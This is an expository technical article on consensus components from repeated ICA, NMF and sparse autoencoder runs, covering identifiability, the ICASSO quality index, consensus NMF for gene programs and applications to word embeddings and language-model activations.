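# Consensus components from repeated ICA and matrix factorization runs, and what they offer sparse autoencoders

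## Why the same decomposition gives different components each time

Many methods in statistics and machine learning describe data as a sum of recurring patterns, called components. They can split a recording of the magnetic field around the head into signals from the brain, heart, eyes and muscles, or a cell's gene activity into gene programs, which are groups of genes that switch on together. They can also split a language model's activation vector (the list of numbers that a layer computes for one piece of text) into directions, many of which people can match to a topic or a grammatical pattern. One complete fit is called a run. Most of these methods start from random numbers and improve them step by step, and two runs on the same data usually end with different components.

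Researchers in signal processing and genomics dealt with differences between runs by repeating the decomposition many times, clustering the components from all the runs, and keeping one representative, called a consensus component, from each cluster that recurs. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to interpret neural networks, have the same problem with far more components. Whether the same method suits them depends first on why runs disagree.

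### Three decompositions

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each measurement as a mixture of hidden sources:

x = As

Here x is the vector of measurements at one moment, s is the vector of source values, and A is the mixing matrix. ICA looks for an unmixing matrix W, with s = Wx, that makes the sources as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one source reveals as little as possible about the others. A component is one source together with its column of A, which gives the source's strength at each sensor. ICA usually extracts tens of components. In *ICASSO*, Himberg and Hyvärinen compressed a two-minute recording from 122 magnetic sensors to 20 dimensions and extracted 20 components from it.

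Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) starts from a table X without negative entries, with one column for each data point (a cell, a photograph, a document), and approximates it by a product:

X ≈ UV, with every entry of U and V zero or positive

The columns of U are the components, and V holds the amount of each component in each data point. Since no entry is negative, components can only add to one another, not cancel. The number of components is again modest. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, fitted 49 components to 13,232 photographs of faces and got recognizable parts of faces. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, found 31 gene programs in 52,600 cells from lab-grown brain tissue.

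A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b′

The encoder matrix E and the sparsity rule σ turn x into a code z that is mostly zeros, and the decoder matrix D turns the code back into x̂, the reconstruction; b and b′ are learned offsets. With ReLU, σ sets negative entries to zero, and training adds an L1 penalty on the summed size of the code's entries, which pushes most of the rest to zero too. The TopK rule keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Its row of E determines when it fires, and its column of D, the decoder vector, is what it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder vectors, also called atoms, form the dictionary, which is overcomplete when it has more vectors than the activation space has dimensions, as SAE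 dictionaries nearly always do. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on 768-dimensional activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. Their dictionaries are small for SAEs, many of which have tens or hundreds of thousands of latents, and the largest have millions.

The usual measure of similarity between two components is cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors after both are scaled to length one. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

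### Harmless and real differences

Some runs differ only in how they represent the same components. Component 3 of one run may be component 17 of another. In ICA, doubling a source and halving its column of the mixing matrix A, or flipping the sign of both, also leaves the product of A and the sources s unchanged. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) adds shifts, since a constant can move from a source into the model's offset. NMF allows changes of order and scale, but the scale factor must be positive.

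Comparing components by the absolute value of their similarity is right for ICA, but for a standard SAE it would count two distinct latents as one. ReLU and TopK codes normally contain no negative entries, so a latent with decoder vector d and one with −d are not interchangeable. Nelson and colleagues point out that trained dictionaries often contain such near-opposite pairs. Their own definition of agreement between runs ignores sign, which fits the variants they propose, where codes may be negative.

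The real differences between runs are those that remain after the best reordering and rescaling. One source is the optimizer, which improves the fit in small steps and stops when no small step helps, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere. Kotliar and colleagues observed this in simulated data, where they knew the true programs. The data had 15,000 cells of 13 types, and some of the cells also shared an activity program. They ran ICA, NMF and latent Dirichlet allocation (a related method from text analysis) 200 times each and matched every component to the true program it most resembled. The components matched to a single program varied considerably, especially with NMF and latent Dirichlet allocation. In many of the poor solutions, one true program had split into several components, or several programs had merged into one.

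Keeping only the run with the lowest error would rule out runs that stopped at bad points, but it fails when several solutions have the same error. Himberg and Hyvärinen expect this in practice because real data never follow the ICA model exactly, and the score that the algorithm optimizes may then have many equally good minima.

Two dimensions are enough to see it. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and that each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the data form a round cloud. One run of ICA might return the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), another the two diagonals. The point (3, 1) is then either

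3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) or 2.83 · (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 · (0.71, −0.71)

and both sums are right, up to rounding. Both pairs of directions also yield perfectly independent sources, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation. Yet the absolute cosine similarity between a direction from one pair and a direction from the other is only 0.71, which is as badly as two perpendicular pairs in a plane can agree. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the general argument. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its means and covariances, and n variables have roughly n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to fix the n² entries of a mixing matrix. ICA assumes sources that are not Gaussian, and this cloud breaks the assumption. The algorithm will still return two directions.

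The same thing can happen in NMF even when the data fit the model perfectly. For three data points and two candidate pairs of components, the table gives the amount of each component in each point.

| Data point | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

Both reconstructions are exact and contain no negative numbers. The same is true of a third, with (3, 1) and (1, 3), and of infinitely many others. Fu and colleagues describe NMF geometrically as a search for a cone that encloses the data and stays inside the non-negative region. When there is room between the outermost data points and the axes, many cones meet both conditions.

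The components also depend on the sample. Even if the data follow the model exactly and the optimizer always finds the best solution, a second recording of the same brain would give slightly different components. This error is easy to overlook because it shows up only when the data change, and runs that differ only in their random starting point all use the same sample.

### When the data determine the components

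Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. In practice, researchers relax this definition by ignoring changes of order, sign and scale. Identifiability is a property of the model, not the algorithm, so an optimizer that stops too early can still give different components for an identifiable model.

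For ICA with as many sources as measurements, the condition for identifying the sources is that at most one of them is Gaussian. Mixing adds independent variables together, and their sum is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions in the data are the unmixed sources. Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise if no source contains an independent Gaussian part and the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent. The case closest to an SAE has more sources than measurements. For this case, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) restates a known result that, if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns lie along the same line.

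NMF requires more, and the classic condition is separability, which means that for every component, some data point contains only that component. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to the "pure-pixel assumption" in satellite image analysis, which is that each material on the ground has a pixel showing only that material. An algorithm that relies on separability picks its components from among the data points. In the table above, it would choose the two outermost points, (2, 1) and (1, 2), every time. If the true components were the axes, that choice would be wrong, because no data point would be pure.

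Plain NMF does not restrict where its components lie, so a unique factorization requires conditions on both U and V. The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability and does not require pure data points. Roughly, each component has to be absent from some data points, and the points have to be spread widely enough. If both factors meet this condition, the exact factorization is unique, but *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely that both will in practice, because often only one is sparse. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that most data sets do not satisfy separability for both factors.

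*Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example in which a factorization stops being unique as the components overlap more. Every data point contains one of three components at strength 1, another at strength α and none of the third, and the components themselves have the same structure. The factorization is unique at α = 0.1 and 0.3, but at 0.5 and 0.7 a second factorization fits exactly as well. The paper also shows that when the noise-free factorization is unique, small enough noise causes only small errors in the components.

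*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes when the codes of a sparse dictionary can be recovered. The codes must be sparse enough, and the atoms distinct enough, that two different sparse codes never produce the same vector. If atom 3 equals atom 1 plus atom 2, this condition fails even for codes with at most two active atoms, because adding atoms 1 and 2 gives the same vector as atom 3 alone.

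Recovering an unknown dictionary takes varied data on top of that. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that the dictionary is then unique up to order and scale, and that small noise shifts it only slightly. Their condition on the atoms is mild, and almost every matrix of suitable size meets it. The amount of data is another matter. For m atoms with k active at a time, the theorem guarantees the result from

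N = m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m

data points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. With the 4,096 latents and 40 active ones of the Pythia SAEs, N exceeds 10¹⁰⁰, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. The formula gives an amount that suffices, and far less may do, so it is no proof that SAEs must disagree. It does mean that the theorem gives no assurance at this size.

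Results about SAEs also rely on sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the true features are the unique best solution in the limit where a data point almost never contains more than one feature. This requires that the SAE has exactly as many latents as features and that the features do not overlap positively. Outside that limit, full recovery fails in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows up to a fixed number of features per data point, but requires each feature to be reasonably strong on average wherever it is present.

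Even with a stable dictionary, SAEs can produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which two encoders reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents for the same input. They also prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes if both reconstruct the data almost perfectly, the atoms that fire on any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and the latents fire in varied enough combinations. Real SAEs have a sizeable reconstruction error, so the theorem describes a target more than current practice. Optimization may also cause differences between runs. A version with a more powerful encoder reconstructed Pythia's activations best but agreed less from run to run, from which they infer that optimization is the main remaining barrier.

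Principal component analysis (PCA) has none of these problems. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are all distinct, the answer is unique up to sign. In the round cloud they are equal, so PCA has no preferred directions there either. PCA's answer is unique because the directions must be perpendicular and ordered by variance, but there is no reason to expect gene programs to meet those requirements. In the simulations of Kotliar and colleagues, PCA gave the same components in every run, but they were blends of the true programs.

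An analyst with real data can rarely check the identifiability conditions for ICA, NMF or sparse dictionary learning, because most of them concern the sources, programs or features that the analysis is meant to find. Consensus methods instead assume that components determined by the data will recur across runs with different random initializations, while those that depend on the optimizer's starting point will not.

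Choi and colleagues offer some support for this from synthetic data with a known dictionary. They trained several kinds of SAE, and a method of their own, in 16 settings that differed in the size of the dictionary and in how unevenly its atoms occurred. When runs agreed more with one another, they also tended to agree more with the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. But each point in that correlation is a whole method in one setting. A consensus procedure needs a similar relationship to hold among the components of a single method, so that the data determine the components that recur across runs.

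## ICASSO: clustering independent components from many runs

Himberg and Hyvärinen released ICASSO in 2003 to show users of ICA which of their components are reliable. They call each component from a single run an estimate, and the software clusters the estimates from many runs by the similarity of their signals. A reliable component should appear as a tight cluster of estimates, and an unreliable one as scattered points.

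### From separate runs to clusters

ICASSO uses FastICA, a common ICA algorithm that works in two stages, as Liu and Han explain in *ICA Lens* (2026). FastICA first whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. It then looks for the rotation that makes the signals as non-Gaussian as possible. Each row of the resulting unmixing matrix holds the weights that turn the measurements into one component's signal.

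After M runs, ICASSO stacks the M unmixing matrices into one tall matrix W. With 20 components per run and 15 runs, W has 300 rows. One product then gives the correlations between all 300 signals:

R = WΣWᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The entry rᵢⱼ of R is the covariance of signals i and j, which is also their correlation because FastICA gives every signal variance 1. ICASSO measures similarity by the absolute value, σᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ|, since ICA does not determine the sign of a component.

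Because Σ is in the formula, ICASSO compares signals rather than weights. Suppose two sensors sit side by side and record almost the same thing, and one estimate puts all its weight on the first sensor while another puts it all on the second. The two rows of weights are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0, but the signals are almost identical, so ICASSO would treat the estimates as near copies.

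ICASSO forms clusters by average linkage. Every estimate starts as its own cluster. At each step the software merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, until only one cluster remains. The order of the merges forms a tree, and cutting the tree at the level where it has L branches gives L clusters. According to Aalto University's *Icasso documentation*, L equals the number of dimensions by default, though users can change it. Himberg and Hyvärinen considered two other rules for merging. Single linkage uses only the most similar pair of members, so one stray estimate between two groups can join them. Complete linkage uses only the least similar pair, and in their tests it joined clusters inconsistently when they asked for fewer clusters than the data had dimensions.

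ICASSO represents each cluster by its centrotype, the estimate from an actual run with the largest sum of similarities to the other members. The members can also be averaged, but differing signs complicate this because an estimate and its sign-flipped copy would cancel. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider either kind of representative more reliable than a component from a single run. That is plausible, but they tried ICASSO on a brain recording whose true sources are unknown, so they could not check it directly. Centrotypes can come from different runs, so their signals may be slightly correlated, unlike those from a single FastICA run, which are exactly uncorrelated. Users who need uncorrelated signals have to correct for this afterwards.

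The software also plots every estimate as a point on a map, with similar estimates close together and an outline around each cluster. Himberg and Hyvärinen intended users to study this map alongside the numbers, because they found no formula that reliably picked the right number of clusters.

### The quality index

For every cluster C, ICASSO computes a quality index:

I(C) = average σᵢⱼ over all i and j in C − average σᵢⱼ over all i in C and j outside C

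The first average measures how tight the cluster is, and the second measures how close it is to the components outside it. An ideal cluster has an index of 1.

Suppose three runs find two components each, and the six estimates form two clusters with one member from each run. Let any two different estimates have a similarity of 0.98 within the first cluster, 0.55 within the second, and 0.10 across clusters. The first average covers 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, because the formula counts each pair of different estimates in both orders and also pairs each estimate with itself. The three self-pairs each have a similarity of 1.

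First cluster: (3 · 1 + 6 · 0.98) / 9 − 0.10 ≈ 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89

Second cluster: (3 · 1 + 6 · 0.55) / 9 − 0.10 = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

The self-pairs barely affect the first cluster's index, but they raise the second's considerably. In the extreme case, a cluster consists of one estimate from each of M runs, all with zero similarity to each other. The M self-pairs then contribute M to the sum, and the other pairs contribute 0. Dividing by the M² pairs gives an average of 1/M, which is 0.33 for three runs and 0.07 for fifteen. The next table shows how the index changes with more runs or without the self-pairs, with the outside similarity kept at 0.10.

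| Similarity between different estimates in the cluster | Index, 3 runs | Index, 15 runs | Index without self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 (no closer than to outsiders) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The distortion from including self-pairs hardly matters with 15 runs. But a cluster of unrelated estimates still scores 0.30 when there are only three runs, so it is better to leave the self-pairs out in that case.

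Small clusters have the same problem however many runs there are, because the formula depends on the number of members, not the number of runs. If a single odd estimate forms its own cluster, its inside average is 1 and its index is just under 1, even though the component appeared only once. Users of the index therefore also need to know how many runs contributed to each cluster.

Brain researchers often accept components with an index above 0.8. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* cites earlier studies that used this threshold for two kinds of brain scan. The threshold is somewhat stricter with more runs. If the average similarity to estimates outside the cluster is 0.05, pairs of different estimates within it need an average similarity of 0.84 to reach the threshold with 20 runs, but only 0.78 with three. The threshold is a convention, not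 a significance test. Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* provides a test for a related question, which is whether components from several data sets, such as different people or two halves of one recording, are more similar across data sets than chance would explain.

### Three ways of rerunning

Himberg and Hyvärinen offer three ways to make the runs differ.

The simplest way to repeat ICA is to keep the data the same and change the random starting point. This tests algorithmic reliability, in ICASSO's terminology. If the estimated components scatter, either the optimizer keeps stopping at different poor solutions or several solutions are equally good. If they cluster tightly, the algorithm finds the same component in this sample whatever its starting point, but another sample might still give a different one.

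The second way is to keep the starting point and bootstrap the data. From a recording with N samples, ICASSO draws N samples at random with replacement, so some samples repeat and about 37% are left out. This tests statistical reliability, or how much a component depends on the particular samples drawn. It does not fully separate the two kinds of reliability, because a small change in the data can also lead the optimizer from the same starting point to a different solution.

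The third way changes both at once. It is the strictest of the three, since a component has to recur despite both changes. When a component fails, the analyst needs the other two modes to tell which change was responsible. *Icasso algorithm*, the documentation of a later Python version called stabilized-ica, also lists numerical instability, data that do not fit the ICA model, and samples that are too small as possible underlying causes of a low index.

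*Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* notes that the similarities in R need extra normalization when the runs use bootstrapped data. FastICA gives each signal variance 1 on the resampled data, but the signal's variance on the original data will be slightly different, so the entries of R are not exact correlations.

The unit to resample depends on what the analyst wants to know. Resampling individual time points from one person's recording tests whether a component would recur in another recording of the same person under the same conditions. This test is probably too lenient, because neighbouring time points resemble each other, so a recording contains less independent information than its number of samples suggests. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, a study of 1,084 people, resampled whole participants with replacement.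 A component that recurs under that scheme does not depend on a few unusual participants.

Results can still vary after clustering many runs. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* ran the whole ICASSO procedure four times for each of five frequency bands and compared the brain maps with networks known from other scans. The correlations varied so much between the four repetitions that choosing the best frequency band for a network seemed arbitrary. The paper did not test the differences statistically, but repeating the entire procedure at least once is an easy safeguard.

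### A two-minute recording of the brain

Himberg and Hyvärinen demonstrated ICASSO on their magnetoencephalography recording, which had 17,730 samples from 122 magnetic sensors around the head. They kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 45 Hz and used PCA to reduce the data to 20 dimensions, which removes noise and makes overfitting less likely. Each analysis ran ICA 15 times with 20 components per run, giving 300 estimates. ICASSO compared all 44,850 pairs of estimates and sorted the estimates into 20 clusters.

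This recording was a useful test because earlier studies had identified some of its sources. Besides brain activity, the sensors had picked up eye movements, the heartbeat, muscles used in biting, and a digital watch. If recurrence indicates that a component is real, these sources should rank high.

They did. In the analysis that Himberg and Hyvärinen describe in detail, with new starting points on fixed data, the 11 clusters with the highest quality index were:

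| Rank by quality index | Source |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Eye movements |
| 3 | Heartbeat |
| 4 | Unknown |
| 5 and 6 | Muscle activity from biting |
| 7 | Digital watch |
| 8 to 11 | Unknown |

The index fell more steeply after these 11 clusters. When Himberg and Hyvärinen repeated the analysis, the same four sources always ranked in the top four, in the same order except that the two eye-movement sources sometimes swapped places. The next seven usually stayed in the top 11.

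The ranking is good evidence that ICASSO can find strong, distinctive signals, but weaker evidence that it can find faint ones, because the sources that could be checked were mostly large disturbances. The biting sources became less reliable in some repetitions, especially when Himberg and Hyvärinen changed FastICA's measure of non-Gaussianity. The recording was the same, so a real source can get a lower index because of a setting in the algorithm.

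The fourth-ranked source interested Himberg and Hyvärinen most. It recurred in every repetition and under the other settings, but they did not know what produced it or whether its origin was physiological. A year later, in *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization* (2004), Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito tried the method on both magnetoencephalography and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Again the components they expected were reliable, but so were some with no obvious interpretation. They considered these worth investigating, which is a reasonable use of the index. Researchers can use it to choose which components to examine, but they need other evidence to determine whether a component comes from the brain or from something else, such as a wristwatch.

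### Word embeddings in three languages

ICASSO can also be used on data that doesn't come from sensors. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) applied it to word embeddings, the vectors that a language-processing system learns for words. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the individual numbers in a vector usually mean nothing to a reader. ICA replaces these numbers with amounts of independent components, and the words with the largest amounts of a component show what it is about. If those words are "apple", "banana" and "peach", the component probably stands for fruit.

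Li and colleagues took 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, they ran ICA 10 times on the same data and grouped the resulting 3,000 estimates into 300 clusters. The quality index dropped clearly once it reached 0.8, so they used that value as the threshold. This left 118 clusters for English (39%), 104 for Chinese (35%) and 64 for Japanese (21%).

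Most of the 300 directions from a single run would therefore not have met this standard, even though every run used the same 50,000 words. A researcher who looked at only one run could not have told which directions met it. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese did better than Japanese because of differences in the dictionary they used to select some of the words, but they did not test this. They also did not report bootstrapped runs, so their numbers measure only algorithmic reliability.

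They then asked whether the three languages share components, using an earlier method by Hyvärinen and a colleague for finding brain components shared by several people. The comparison matches words by meaning, so if an English component has large values for "boat" and "sail", a matching Japanese component should have large values for their translations. The method calculates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two components were independent, corrects for the large number of comparisons, and clusters the components whose similarity is still significant.

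Li and colleagues gave the method the 118 components with the highest quality index from each language, 354 in all. It placed 120 of them in 47 clusters, 26 of which contained components from all three languages. One of the 26 groups "boat, sail, buoy" in English with words for fishing, fishermen and whaling in Japanese and Chinese. Others concern religion, film, mathematics and the army.

The shared themes are striking because the embeddings were trained separately, but three details weaken the result. First, 54 of the 118 Japanese components in the comparison were below the 0.8 threshold. Second, with so many words, even a weak similarity is statistically significant. The smallest correlation that counted was about 0.15 for establishing a cluster and 0.11 for adding a component to one, far too low to be accepted as a match between two runs. Third, the human evaluation shows only how far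 the judges agreed with one another. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched components belonged together, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that the matches agree fairly well with human judgement, but the judges would also have agreed if they had all rejected the same matches.

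Li and colleagues did not compare the languages' least reproducible components, so their study does not show whether components that recur across runs are more likely to recur in another language. Evidence that they are would have been a much stronger argument for ICASSO.

### Activations of language models

Word embeddings assign each word one fixed vector, unlike a language model's activations, which depend on all the preceding text. Li and colleagues also tried ICA on contextual embeddings from BERT, an early language model, but it did not converge. They attribute this mainly to a lack of text available in all three languages.

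Researchers have had more general doubts about ICA for such data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that classical ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions, whereas networks probably represent more features than that. The features may not be independent, either. The survey cites Liu and Han as more recent evidence in ICA's favour.

Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They first had to get FastICA to converge. The algorithm normally stops when every component is barely changing between steps, but on language-model activations a few components often keep changing. With the standard rule and unprocessed activations, FastICA succeeded on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length one and accepted a layer once 95% of its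 components had settled, which raised the number to 10. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

An expert examined 50 settled components from each model and labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence, using labels such as "gaming language" or "legal case citation". A second expert tested those labels on new sentences and found 121 supported and the other 6 partly supported. Some components also resembled vectors in published SAE dictionaries. The median sampled component from each model had a cosine similarity of about 0.43 to its nearest SAE vector, and the best reached about 0.7.

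None of this shows that another run would find the same components. Liu and Han call a component stable when it has stopped changing within one fit. ICASSO tests whether separate fits converge to the same components, and a component that is stable within one fit may not reappear in another. In the round Gaussian cloud, every run converges immediately, but each finds different directions. Liu and Han's experiments compare ICA with other methods, but they don't compare ICA runs from different starting points. Their labels show that many components are interpretable, which is valuable, but a component that appears in only one run out of ten may be interpretable too.

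Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, reran ICA on the output of embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. They wanted to know whether the component that differs most between English sentences and their translations depended on ICA's starting point. For each combination of four models and ten language pairs, they fitted ICA with 32 components eight times and compared that component across the runs. It was consistently similar in 36 of the 40 cases (all ten language pairs in two of the models, nine in the third and seven in the fourth).

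This is encouraging, but it covers only one component per case, and a difference as plain as the one between two languages is presumably among the easiest for ICA to find. Myntti and colleagues correlated the weights (the rows of the unmixing matrices), whereas ICASSO would have correlated the signals. Rows that look different can still give similar signals, so some of the four failures may be less serious than they appear.

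One of the failures shows why it helps to cluster the runs. For Ukrainian in the model bge-m3, six of the eight runs agreed with one another, and the other two matched only each other. Clustering would separate these two solutions, whereas an average over all pairs of runs would suggest a single, moderately reliable component. The quality index alone would not show which solution was more common, because a tight cluster can have an index close to 1 whether it has six members or two.

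Nobody in these studies ran the full ICASSO procedure on a language model's internal activations, but there is no obstacle in principle. ICA finds at most as many components as the data have dimensions, and this makes matching between runs unusually simple. After whitening, the components of one run are perpendicular axes. If two runs on the same data each extract all k components, both have a complete set of k axes for the same k-dimensional space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations between one estimate from the first run and all k estimates from the second then add up to 1:

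r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ² = 1

At most one of these correlations can exceed 0.71 in absolute value, because the squares of two such correlations would add up to more than 1. Each estimate therefore has at most one close counterpart in any other run. If an estimate has a correlation of 0.98 with one estimate in another run, the squares of its other correlations with that run add up to only 0.04. This keeps different clusters well apart and makes the number of dimensions a natural first choice for the number of clusters.

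This guarantee does not hold for an SAE dictionary with more vectors than dimensions, because its vectors cannot all be perpendicular. A latent may have several close counterparts in another run, for example when that run splits it into two latents that both resemble it.

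## Consensus NMF: filtering, clustering and refitting gene programs

Kotliar and colleagues developed consensus NMF because they had found split and merged gene programs in single runs. Like ICASSO, it pools the components from many runs and clusters them. It also discards components that appear in too few runs, and after clustering it re-estimates how much of each component every cell contains.

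### Gene programs

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA molecules called transcripts. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the transcripts of every gene in each of thousands of cells, which gives a table without negative numbers, as NMF requires. Kotliar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gene program in such data: identity programs, which each belong to one cell type, such as liver cells, and activity programs, which can run in several cell types, for example while cells divide or respond to a lack of oxygen.

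Activity programs are harder to find. Many cells express little besides their identity program, so a biologist can estimate it by grouping similar cells and averaging them. No cell expresses an activity program alone. A dividing muscle cell is still a muscle cell, and a method that sorts cells into groups must put it either with the muscle cells or with the dividing cells. NMF can describe it as a mixture, for instance

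cell ≈ 0.7 · muscle program + 0.3 · division program

The amounts 0.7 and 0.3 are the cell's usages of the two programs. NMF can likewise represent a doublet (two cells mistakenly recorded as one) as a mixture of two identity programs.

Before running NMF, Kotliar and colleagues select the 2,000 genes with the most excess variation and rescale each to variance 1, so that a few very active genes do not dominate the fit. They select the genes first because rescaling would magnify the noise in genes that barely vary. They don't subtract each gene's average, since that would create negative numbers.

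### From many runs to one set of programs

Kotliar and colleagues adapted their procedure from cancer research. Mutations in a tumour have several causes, such as tobacco smoke or ultraviolet light, and each produces a characteristic mix of mutation types, called a mutational signature. In *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013) looked for these signatures by running NMF repeatedly on counts of 96 mutation types. They measured how well the signatures from different runs agreed and averaged them. In a test on 100 simulated genomes with ten known signatures, the averaged signatures had a mean cosine similarity above 0.98 to the true ones.

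Alexandrov and colleagues bootstrapped the data before each run. Kotliar and colleagues changed only the random starting point, because they worked with rescaled data rather than raw counts. In ICASSO's terms, Kotliar and colleagues' runs test algorithmic but not statistical reliability.

Consensus NMF begins with R runs on the same table, each with K components. In the simulations, 200 runs with 14 components each gave a pool of 2,800 components. The software scales each one to length one because NMF does not determine a component's scale.

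The software then filters the pool. For each component u, it finds the L components nearest to it and averages their distances:

D(u) = (1/L) · Σ ‖u − u′‖, summed over the L nearest neighbours u′, with L = ρR

It keeps u only if D(u) is below a threshold τ. The user chooses both ρ and τ. The setting ρ is roughly the share of runs that must contain a close copy of a component for it to be kept, and τ determines how close the copies must be. Kotliar and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 for all their data, so with 200 runs the software uses 60 neighbours.

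Suppose that copies of a component lie 0.02 apart and everything else in the pool is at distance 1. With 200 runs and the threshold of 0.03 from the simulations, the filter gives these results:

| Runs that contain the component | Close copies among the 60 neighbours | Average distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 0.02 | kept |
| 61 | 60 | 0.02 | kept |
| 55 | 54 | 0.12 | removed |
| 20 | 19 | 0.69 | removed |
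| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | removed |

The filter therefore works almost like a threshold, keeping components that appear in at least about 30% of the runs. Extra support beyond that makes no difference, so a component found in 61 runs counts as much as one found in 150.

The distance thresholds are strict. For two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c,

‖u − u′‖² = 2 − 2c

so a distance of 0.03 corresponds to a similarity of 0.9996. The threshold of 0.10 for the brain organoids, the lab-grown brain tissue, corresponds to 0.995.

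K-means then groups the remaining components into K clusters, where K is the number of components in each run. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns every component to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This groups versions of the same program from different runs without matching the runs pair by pair. Because k-means always returns K clusters, it has to split another program's cluster if the filter has removed every version of one program.

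For each cluster, the software builds a consensus component by taking the median weight of each gene. If five runs give a gene the weights 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.60, the median is 0.20, whereas the one outlier raises the mean to 0.28. Using the median therefore protects against faulty components that the filter missed. Unlike ICASSO's centrotype, the resulting vector may not match any component that a run produced.

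The usages from the original runs no longer fit these medians. Usages depend on all the components available, as a small example shows. If the components are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the data point (2, 1) contains 2 of the first. If they are (1, 0) and (2, 1), the same point contains none of the first, because the second accounts for all of it. Averaging usages from different runs would mix answers to different questions. Consensus NMF instead holds the median programs g₁, …, g_K fixed and finds new usages v₁, …, v_K for each cell x:

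minimize ‖x − (v₁g₁ + … + v_K g_K)‖², with every v zero or positive

This refit is a nonnegative least-squares problem. It has no local minima worse than the best solution, so the random starting point no longer matters. The software then rescales each cell's usages to add up to 1.

In a second refit, the software fixes the usages instead of the programs and estimates how strongly each program expresses every gene, including those outside the 2,000 selected earlier. The estimates are in transcripts per million, a unit biologists can interpret directly.

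Kotliar and colleagues also tried the procedure on ICA and latent Dirichlet allocation. ICA does not determine the sign of its components, so they first gave the components a common orientation based on the sign of each one's median usage across the cells.

### Why outliers tend to be merged or split programs

According to Kotliar and colleagues, the components the filter removes tend to be noise, mergers of several programs, or fragments of one. This may be because correct recoveries of a program differ only by small errors from run to run and so lie close together, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways.

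Suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two true programs and that some runs merge them. One run might produce (0.8, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, and the distance between them is 0.28, nearly three times the organoid threshold, even though their cosine similarity is 0.96. Runs can also merge different pairs of programs, and 14 programs form 91 possible pairs. Faulty components are therefore likely to be scattered, while correct ones cluster together.

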